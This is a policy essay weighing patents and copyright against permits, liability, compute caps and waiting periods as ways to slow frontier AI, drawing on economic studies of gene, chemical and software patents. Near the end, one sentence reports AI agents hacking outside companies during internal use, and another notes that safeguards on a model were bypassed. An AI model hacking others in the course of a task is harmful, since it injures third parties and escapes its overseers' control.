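From 1999 to 2001, Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA (read the order of its chemical letters). The public project posted its data online within a day. Celera let people see its sequences only if they agreed not to pass them on, and it required a license for commercial uses. Drug companies paid it $5 million to $15 million a year. These restrictions rested on contracts, not patents, and they lasted two years at most, because the public project had sequenced the same genes itself by 2003.

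In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared 1,682 Celera genes with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had prioritized genes of known medical importance. After adjusting for this, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

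Her best check compared Celera's genes only with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which it was sequenced. Scientists were slower to link the 2003 genes to diseases and other traits, and those genes never caught up. The data fit a simple model in which a gene permanently lost a year of research for each extra year of restriction.

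The short restriction had a lasting effect, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to delay a technology. But Celera's entry also seems to have accelerated the sequencing. The public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. The hope of selling the data may have led to the genome being sequenced sooner, even though the restrictions then held back its use.

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) found that patents on genes did not slow later research on those genes. It compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The two groups attracted similar amounts of research both before and after the applications, and the estimates generally rule out any change larger than 5 to 15 percent. A second test, based on differences in how often patent examiners approve applications, gave a similar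 but less precise result.

Sampat and Williams think disclosure explains the difference. Whether or not the Patent Office granted a patent, anyone could look up the DNA sequences from the application in a public database, while Celera forbade its users to share what they saw. If that is right, withholding information slows research more than publishing it and charging for its use. Alternatively, the gene patents may have been too narrow to cover most later research. Few of them reached a court, so nobody knows how broadly judges would have read them.

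### Patents that courts struck down

Galasso and Schankerman (2014), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, found that citations to a patent rose by about 50 percent after the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, invalidated it. A computer assigns three judges at random to each case, and some judges are more inclined than others to invalidate patents. The study used this random assignment to compare invalidated patents with patents that were upheld. Later applicants must still cite an invalid patent where it is relevant, so citations remain a fair measure of the work that builds on it. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that new work caused it, not publicity from the case.

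The effect varies widely by industry. Galasso and Schankerman estimate that invalidating a patent raised citations to it by 178 percent in computers and communications, 203 percent in electronics, and 320 percent in medical instruments and biotechnology, though the electronics result loses statistical significance when that field is analyzed alone. They found no effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. In the affected industries, a product usually combines many patents held by many different owners, so a developer has more negotiations that can fail.

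Company size mattered even more. The whole effect came from small firms building on the patents of large ones, whose patents the small firms cited about 520 percent more. The effect was not significant for patents owned by small and medium-sized firms.

Some of the new citations probably came from inventors who switched from a similar patent to the one that had become free to use, but Galasso and Schankerman estimate that switching explains at most a fifth of the rise. A larger limitation is that companies take only valuable patents to the Federal Circuit, so the result may not apply to ordinary ones.

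The effect was smaller for European patents. *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation* (Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied patents that rivals challenged at the European Patent Office soon after they were granted. Invalidating a patent raised citations to it by 16 percent on average. For the least valuable inventions, negotiating a license probably cost more than the deal was worth. For the most valuable ones, the new work came mainly from the owner's competitors, and Gaessler and colleagues conclude that owners had been unwilling to license to them. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing owners deliberately refusing to license, although they were protecting profits and could still use the inventions themselves.

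### Access that governments forced open

During the First World War, the United States confiscated enemy-owned patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the chemical patents, most of them German, to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, of which 336 received at least one license. American inventors later patented about 20 percent more in the 336 fields than in the others.

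The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents left out practical know-how. In a court test in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a German gout drug by following its patent. American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, because the German company BASF had kept essential details out of its patent application.

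American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But French inventors, who couldn't get the licenses, showed no similar rise in the same fields. The larger problem for anyone interested in slowing a technology is that the study measures how fast Americans caught up with Germany, so it provides little evidence about whether the patents had held back the world's most advanced chemistry.

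Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that German inventors patented 28 percent more in fields where US firms had received compulsory licenses to German-owned American patents. Some of the extra patents were of low quality, but patents whose owners paid to keep them for at least five years still increased by 17 percent. The rise was strongest where there had been little competition, so the licenses may have pushed complacent companies to invent more.

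A 1956 antitrust settlement with the US government required the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that this raised follow-on innovation by 17 percent, mainly through young and small companies. The study compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents owned by other firms, so the estimate could be wrong if Bell's inventions were about to become more useful for some other reason.

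In the final version of the study, published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues report a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Bell still bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, so rivals in telecommunications had few potential customers even with free access to the patents, which had not been the main obstacle there.

### Laboratory mice and German textbooks

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on mice genetically engineered to develop cancer and on a tool for switching mouse genes on and off. It restricted how researchers could share the mice and wanted a share of income from later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, the NIH persuaded DuPont to relax these terms for academics.

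*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared papers about the affected mice with papers about other engineered mice. According to Williams, an early version of the study found that citations rose by 20 to 40 percent. The final version reports that openness brought in new researchers, who explored a wider range of questions, and that scientists did not create fewer new mice. But the agreements made the mice cheaper and easier to share as well as freer to use, so the study can't isolate the effect of the patents.

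Copyright can slow research too, mainly by making books expensive. In 1942, the US government began letting American publishers reprint German science books without the German owners' permission. The economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser found that prices fell by about 25 percent and that citations in new English-language research rose by 67 percent, compared with Swiss books that the program did not cover. Scientists at poorer institutions gained most. This comparison could be misleading because American publishers chose which books to reprint, and may have chosen those scientists were about to need. As a further check, Biasi and Moser compared how often research in English and research in other languages cited the reprinted books, and again found a rise in English-language citations.

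This result is only a rough guide to the effects of a license requirement for AI training, because an AI developer can usually replace one text with another, while a library that couldn't afford a chemistry handbook had no substitute for it.

### Weaker software patents

None of these experiments involved AI models, and the nearest evidence concerns software. The Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* decision made many software patents unenforceable, and Utku Acikalin and three colleagues (2022) compared companies by how many of their patents were at risk. Large companies gained sales and faced fewer lawsuits. Small ones lost profits to larger competitors, although they spent more on research and asked more employees to sign nondisclosure agreements.

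A small software firm can therefore suffer from other companies' patents and still depend on its own. The small firms' shift toward secrecy also makes it harder to measure progress through patents.

### Watt's steam engine

In 1769, James Watt patented a steam engine with a separate condenser, which used much less coal than earlier engines. Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) that the patent held back steam power. Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while it lasted, and more than 4,000 a year over the following 30 years. Fuel efficiency barely improved under the patent, but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

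Watt readily licensed his engine, often for a third of the value of the coal it saved, but he was much less willing to let other engineers improve it. Jonathan Hornblower invented an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders, and when he asked Parliament to extend his patent, Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, helped defeat the request.

George Selgin and John Turner (2011) reply that the later gains came mainly from high-pressure steam. High-pressure engines could run without a condenser, so Watt's patent didn't block them. Engineers avoided high pressure because boilers of the time could explode. Selgin and Turner even suggest that the patent encouraged Richard Trevithick to develop his high-pressure engine as a way around it.

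The timing is also evidence against the view that the patent alone held back steam engines. Cornish mine engines, which later became the most efficient in the world, improved little in the decade after the patent expired. Progress came after 1811, when mine managers began to publish how each engine performed. But the best Cornish engines combined high pressure with a condenser, which would have infringed the patent before 1800. Watt probably delayed some improvements to his own kind of engine, but the figures for Britain as a whole don't show that he delayed steam power by decades.

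### The Wright brothers' aircraft

The Wright brothers' US patent of 1906 covered their method of keeping an aircraft level from side to side. Courts read it broadly enough to include ailerons, the hinged flaps that their rival Glenn Curtiss used. The Wrights sued him in 1909 and won their final appeal in 1914. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its aircraft industry was far behind Europe's, and American pilots mostly fought in French and British planes. The government then pressed manufacturers to put their patents into a pool that any member could use for a fixed fee.

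Many historians blame the Wright brothers' patent for the US lag in aviation. Ron Katznelson and John Howells (2015) call this a myth. Glenn Curtiss continued to build and sell aircraft throughout the patent dispute, and Katznelson and Howells found no good evidence that patent owners had stopped production. They blame the US government, which bought very few aircraft before the First World War while European governments bought many.

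American factories built about 400 aircraft in 1916 and 14,000 in 1918, after the patent pool began. But in July 1917 Congress provided $640 million for military aviation, which could alone explain the growth. The lawsuits cost both sides money and distracted them, and may have deterred newcomers. But Curtiss's output is strong evidence that the patent did not stop the industry's main producer.

### How much delay these effects imply

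If follow-on innovation rises 50 percent after a right disappears, from 100 units to 150, the right had been reducing it by a third, not by half. The table converts the studies' results in this way.

| Right removed or weakened | Rise in follow-on work | Shortfall while the right was in force |
|---|---|---|
| US patents struck down (Galasso and Schankerman) | 50% | 33% |
| European patents struck down (Gaessler and colleagues) | 16% | 14% |
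| German chemical patents (Moser and Voena) | 20% | 17% |
| Bell's patents (Watzinger and colleagues) | 17% | 15% |
| Engineered mice (Murray and colleagues) | 20–40% | 17–29% |
| German science books (Biasi and Moser) | 67% | 40% |

Suppose a field needs five years of steady work to reach some goal. If all of that work depends on one patent, and the patent reduces the amount done each year by a third, the field reaches the goal two and a half years later. If only a tenth of the work depends on the patent, the delay is about two months. Most of the studies measure the effect on work that builds on a particular invention, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth for a whole technology.

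### Owners who sell and owners who refuse

Almost all the owners in these studies wanted to make money from their rights. Galasso and Schankerman use a model to show when such an owner will ask for a fee that is too high, the problem that Bessen and Maskin described. Suppose a follow-on product costs $10 million to develop and will be worth either $18 million or $12 million. The developer knows which, but the patent owner doesn't. The owner can ask for a fee of $2 million, which the developer can afford in either case, or $8 million, which the developer can afford only if the product is worth $18 million.

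The higher fee earns the owner more on average if the chance of the valuable product is above 25 percent. At 30 percent, the owner asks for $8 million, and the developer goes ahead only 30 percent of the time. Without the patent, two developers could both try. Each would hesitate for fear of losing the race to the other, but in the model at least one goes ahead 69 percent of the time.

At 20 percent, the result reverses. The owner asks for $2 million and licenses a single developer, who always goes ahead, whereas without the patent at least one developer goes ahead only 64 percent of the time. An owner who wants to sell licenses can therefore slow a technology or speed it up, which helps explain why the studies disagree. If the owner refuses to license anyone, no developer goes ahead in either case, as long as the product needs the patent.

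The measured effects therefore probably understate how much a patent holder could slow innovation by firmly refusing to license an essential invention. The patents on the long QT heart test, discussed earlier, show how complete the blockage can be when there is no substitute.

But a refusal also gives developers a stronger reason to find a substitute. The drug company Bristol Myers said that conflicts with patent holders had made it abandon research on more than 50 proteins linked to cancer. As Sampat and Williams recount, it then licensed another company's method for working on such proteins without infringing the patents. When another inventor patented the use of a crank to turn an engine's up-and-down motion into rotation, Watt used a set of gears instead.

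### Slower fields and missing firms

A patent can reduce the number of firms in a field without delaying its leaders much. In Galasso and Schankerman's study, when a court invalidated a large company's patent, the number of small firms citing it rose by about 285 percent, while citations per firm changed much less, so the patent had mostly kept small firms out. Large firms that cited the same patents showed no significant change. Small firms also accounted for most of the growth after the Bell decree, and in Gross's study they were the most likely to stop patenting after wartime secrecy.

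Losing these firms slows a field if they would have made discoveries that nobody else was pursuing, as the new researchers did with engineered mice. Their loss matters less when progress depends mainly on money and equipment that only large companies have. Training frontier AI models is closer to the second case, so an ordinary patent dispute, like a secrecy order, would probably hurt startups first.

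An activist who owned an important AI patent might do better against large companies than these results suggest. Large companies often settle disputes by trading licenses, because each could sue the other. An activist who makes no products wouldn't face that threat or need anyone's patents. The court study can't show how well this would work, because only 12 of its cases involved patent trolls, and trolls, unlike such an activist, want to be paid.

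### Research that could settle the question

The best test would compare inventions whose owners refused all licenses with similar inventions whose owners sold licenses. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and since *eBay* some judges have probably been more willing than others to grant injunctions, so whether a patent owner wins one may depend partly on chance. Economists could compare patents whose owners won an injunction with patents whose owners received only money, and follow both groups for ten years. They would need to measure how long the whole field took to reach a given level of performance, such as a certain chip speed or medical test accuracy. They should also record how many firms left and whether developers elsewhere carried on.

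Deliberate refusal would appear to slow progress if fields with injunctions reached the same level a year or more later. If they reached it on time but with fewer firms, patents would mainly be changing who does the work.

Researchers could study how much copyright would slow AI without waiting for the courts. A developer could extend the Common Pile experiment, described earlier, to larger models and measure how much extra computing power a model trained only on permitted text needed to match one trained on everything available. If the extra computing power stayed small as the models grew, a license requirement would do little to slow frontier AI. If it increased quickly, the requirement could cause a substantial delay, at least until developers found a replacement for the missing text.

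## Intellectual property compared with permits, funding limits and liability

In *Using Intellectual Property to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Dennis Crouch argues that intellectual property rights help steer what AI developers create but are badly suited to regulating those developers directly. An owner can forbid copying or use, but she can require a company to test its models, correct their biases or protect users' privacy only as a condition of a license. A company that doesn't need the license can ignore those conditions.

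Crouch adds that trade secrets can hinder regulation, because companies use them to withhold information regulators need. For example, the frontier AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes that they haven't fully done so, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

The best reply to Crouch is that intellectual property law already exists and courts enforce it. The New York Times could sue OpenAI without waiting for Congress. A permit system is hard to start. Just Security points out that a president can't lawfully impose one unless an existing or new statute allows it. Only Congress can create and fund an independent agency to issue permits, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

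That reply has been weaker since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used existing export law to force two AI models off the market. The reply also shows only that intellectual property is available, not that it works better than the alternatives.

### Withholding public money

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect of the Bush administration's limits on stem cell funding. As Clancy explains, they counted how often later papers by US and foreign scientists cited important papers on human embryonic stem cells, and compared this with citations of papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both breakthroughs date from 1998, but the limits affected only stem cells.

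US citations to the stem cell papers were at about 80 percent of the baseline before the funding limits were announced in 2001, and fell to about 40 percent afterward. By 2004 they seemed to be back at their earlier level, although the limits were still in force.

Scientists had found ways around the policy. They raised private and state money, worked with foreign colleagues whose governments paid for the research, or set up separate laboratories so they could keep their federal grants for permitted work. The recovery was strongest at the 25 top-ranked universities and among scientists with foreign coauthors.

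If US research fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over three years, the country lost about nine months of work. The delay to the whole field was probably shorter, since the policy did not apply to foreign scientists.

A similar limit would do even less to slow frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of it. The limit would mainly affect universities, including those that study how to make AI safe.

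### Making laboratories safer

After the fatal accident at UCLA in 2008, attendance at the university's laboratory safety classes rose from about 6,000 that year to 22,000 in 2012. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) used publications from 2004 to 2017 to study how the stricter safety rules after the accident affected research at 592 University of California laboratories. The number of publications from laboratories that handled chemicals or biological material did not change relative to the number from laboratories that did theory or computing.

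The rules did change the work of the laboratories most exposed to danger. For 42 laboratories, the economists had enough data to measure how often each had used dangerous compounds before 2008. The eight heaviest users later published about 1.2 fewer articles a year that mentioned such substances. The average laboratory published 7.7 articles a year on all subjects. The drop was largest for flammable substances and for dangerous compounds that no laboratory at UCLA had used before. But the eight laboratories' total output did not fall significantly, which suggests they switched to safer chemicals.

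This is close to what advocates of selective delay want, since dangerous work declined and other work replaced it. But eight laboratories are a small sample, and a modest loss of output could have gone unnoticed. The rules also weren't meant to stop anyone from doing chemistry, so stricter ones might have reduced output more.

### Liability and medical implants

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, implants made by Vitek and Dow Corning injured many patients. Both companies filed for bankruptcy because of the resulting lawsuits, so patients sued their raw material suppliers, such as DuPont. Many large suppliers then stopped selling to any maker of implants.

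Galasso and Luo (2022) compared implants with other medical devices before and after this boycott. According to Clancy, they found that growth in implants slowed after 1990. Implant categories averaged 0.1 to 0.4 fewer applications for FDA approval and 0.3 to 0.5 fewer patents a year than other devices. The categories are narrow (the FDA data has 304), so these small differences can add up. After Congress exempted most suppliers from liability in 1998, implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices.

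When suppliers boycotted implant manufacturers over liability, the number of patents fell more among the most and least cited than among those in between. Liability may therefore be able to delay important inventions, whereas wartime secrecy orders had no detectable effect on the most influential ones. But the boycott was a crude way to make implants safer, because suppliers refused to sell to careful and careless manufacturers alike.

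An AI company facing large damages would have reason to test its models longer. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, put Anthropic's value at $965 billion after a funding round. A catastrophe that cost $5 trillion would bankrupt even a company of that size, and most victims would get only part of what it owed them.

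If courts held chipmakers and cloud providers liable for their customers' models, those suppliers might refuse to serve risky developers, much as DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants after patients sued it. Companies with their own data centers would be harder to cut off.

### Why the leaders slow down least

Top universities recovered fastest from the stem cell limits, and the same pattern appears in other fields. Every group of implant makers cut its patenting, but the firms with the most patents cut theirs much less. Larger firms could more easily offer suppliers contracts and insurance against lawsuits. Foreign firms also suffered less, probably because they could buy from suppliers outside the United States.

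Clancy reports a similar result for drugs, from a study by Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2022). When cheap generic drugs took a larger share of sales in a field of medicine, the typical company sharply reduced its early research in that field. Companies in the top quarter for new products there made no detectable cut, so the burden fell mainly on firms that were already behind, as it did with wartime secrecy.

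A small rise in the cost of all AI research would probably have the same effect, so a government that wants to slow frontier AI has to impose duties that apply only to the largest training runs or the most capable models. Copyright and ordinary patents apply regardless of the size of the training run or the capability of the model.

Clancy also finds, from only a handful of studies, that measures that reduced the profits from an invention worked better than those that made research more expensive. If the finding holds for AI, blocking the sale of a finished model should discourage developers more than charging them for training material.

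Effective limits also attract opposition. Clancy suggests that the few firms or scientists a limit hurts have a strong reason to fight it, while the many people it helps have little reason to organize. Implant makers, for instance, lobbied for the 1998 exemption. AI is unusual because some leading companies are asking for limits, though they may expect to gain from them.

### Permits in all but name

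Trump's order of June 2, 2026, did not authorize mandatory permits, and its voluntary testing scheme was weaker than originally planned. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to test a new model, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation. According to the Brennan Center, David Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

On June 12, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department went much further than the order. In a private letter, it told Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models, but it disabled both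 models for all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks.

OpenAI then agreed to a government request to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners at first. The preview began on June 26, and the government approved a broad launch on July 8.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the result as an involuntary system of advance approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and warns that a president could use such a system to favor political allies or companies he has invested in. In August, the administration reportedly finished the framework for testing models but did not publish it.

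These events show how quickly a government can act. One letter took Anthropic's models away from the public, while the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 has not affected OpenAI's releases. But the delays were short, at 18 days for Fable and 12 for the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and the government did not order either company to stop training new models. It is also unclear whether export law gives officials the power to impose such delays.

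A copyright owner has less power but is more accountable in one respect, because she has to persuade a judge. Anthropic has proposed a similar check on the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the Commerce Department could stop a model's release only by convincing a federal judge in Washington that the model might kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators would have to report such dangers to the department within 72 hours, and no other federal agency could block a release.

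This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but as described it covers only model releases. A model can also do harm while its developer is testing it or using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked outside companies.

### Limits on computing power

A government could also limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. The number of calculations is roughly

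6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion of them and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Some laws already use such figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Developers may pass both thresholds if they accept extra duties. Under a true cap, they would have to stop.

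A cap on the computing power used in training targets the frontier precisely, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But it weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, then after two years a developer that stays under the cap can build a model that would take eight times as much computing power today. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap to hold abilities steady. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which a cap on training doesn't cover.

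Amodei proposes this kind of limit for China. He wants to block its access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centers, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He proposes other restrictions for American companies.

### A voluntary accord and capability thresholds

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord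 could slow a company only if an auditor or the committee found a problem and the company then chose to wait.

OpenAI's capability thresholds could do more, because a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. It proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the text has *N* tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at step *i*, then

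perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*]

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

An inspector could compute perplexity with little computing power and get the same answer as the developer, provided they used the same text and split it into tokens the same way. But further training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay below the threshold while building a more dangerous system. OpenAI would also use other tests, which would help if they measured those skills directly.

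Much of this system doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework OpenAI published in June for detailing how federal law should override state law but saying much less about how to define the thresholds or who would assess the models. OpenAI has since proposed a measure, but governments and developers still have to agree on the thresholds and who will enforce them.

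### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay of November 30 contains five principles for a federal law on frontier AI:

- Companies would assess a new model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and would disclose serious incidents.
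- Government agencies or approved outside organizations would test the models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.
- Officials could stop a company whose safety and security had fallen behind its models' abilities.

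States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz supports the plan but doubts that the risk assessments and tests would stop anyone, because a company could write a report that met the requirements and revealed little.

The waiting period is the most direct attempt to control speed. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it would last about 60 to 90 days, and the regulator could extend it.

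A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the old one. If the new model would make research *s* times faster and the wait lasts *W* days, the delay is

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished. If the new model would speed up research by 20 percent, a 90-day wait costs 15 days. If it would make research ten times faster, the wait costs 81 days. The rule therefore does little now, but it becomes stricter as AI gets better at building AI, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down.

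Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. By the same formula, this would delay its next model by two to 13 days. The company may still use the new model for safety and security research during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research.

### Company pauses and the antitrust problem

Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if its safety and security are not ready by then. Small-scale research has continued. Mynavi News reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow. The reassignments could help even if the six-week delay makes little difference, because they shift skilled people toward safety, much as the stricter rules shifted chemists toward less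 dangerous compounds.

Anthropic has continued to sell new models despite the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI complained that when it paused in September, it didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Amodei argues that voluntary restraint can't be enough on its own, because one company that refuses can put everyone at risk.

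Companies could solve that problem by agreeing to slow down together if they had the antitrust exemption they have asked for. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The companies wouldn't need an exemption if Congress imposed the delay, because each would be obeying a law.

Patents have an advantage here because US law generally lets a patent owner acting alone refuse to license. An activist who owned the patent on a method could therefore block its use without an antitrust exemption. If several owners agreed to refuse together, they could face the same antitrust objection as the AI companies.

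### The measures side by side

The table compares these measures with copyright and patents. The rows on computing limits, thresholds and waiting periods describe proposals.

| Measure | What it targets | Who controls it | How fast it acts | How it ends | How developers avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying works to train or run a model | Copyright owners and courts | Usually years | The owner grants a license, or the law changes | Permitted or synthetic text, training abroad |
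| Patents | One method or product | The patent owner and courts | About two years to obtain, then often years in court | By expiry within 20 years, or sooner by license | Another method, secrecy, work abroad |
| Funding limits | Research that needs public money | The government that pays | As soon as grants stop | The government restores the money | Private, state or foreign money |
| Laboratory safety rules | Dangerous procedures | Regulators and universities | Months to years | Officials relax the rules | Safer kinds of research |
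| Liability | Harmful products, and sometimes their suppliers | Injured people and courts | Usually after harm occurs, though fear of lawsuits can act sooner | Legislators grant an exemption | Insurance, contracts, bankruptcy |
| Permits and export controls | Release of particular models, and possibly training | The government | Days under existing powers, longer if Congress must act | Officials give approval | Continued development and use inside the company |
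| Computing limits | The largest training runs | The government, with help from chipmakers and data centers | At once, after a law and monitoring are in place | Officials raise the limit | Better algorithms, hidden or foreign data centers |
| Capability thresholds | Models above a set ability | Undecided | When a model reaches the threshold | The developer proves its safeguards | Skills that the tests miss |
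| Waiting periods | Using a new model to build the next | A regulator, or the company if voluntary | After each major model | Automatically, unless the regulator extends it | Calling capability work safety research |
| Company pauses | The company's own next model | The company | At once | Whenever the company chooses | No need, since the pause is voluntary |

Ending a delay at the right time matters as much as starting it. Patents and copyrights expire on dates unrelated to the danger, and a copyright owner may stop blocking the technology as soon as someone pays her. An official who issues permits can respond to new evidence, but may also yield to pressure from a donor or a president.

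Lawsuits by private owners have one advantage over all the government measures, in that officials can't simply call them off. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, but he can't withdraw The New York Times's case against OpenAI. If a government refuses to limit AI, copyright may be one of the few legal constraints left, even though it wasn't designed to make AI safe.
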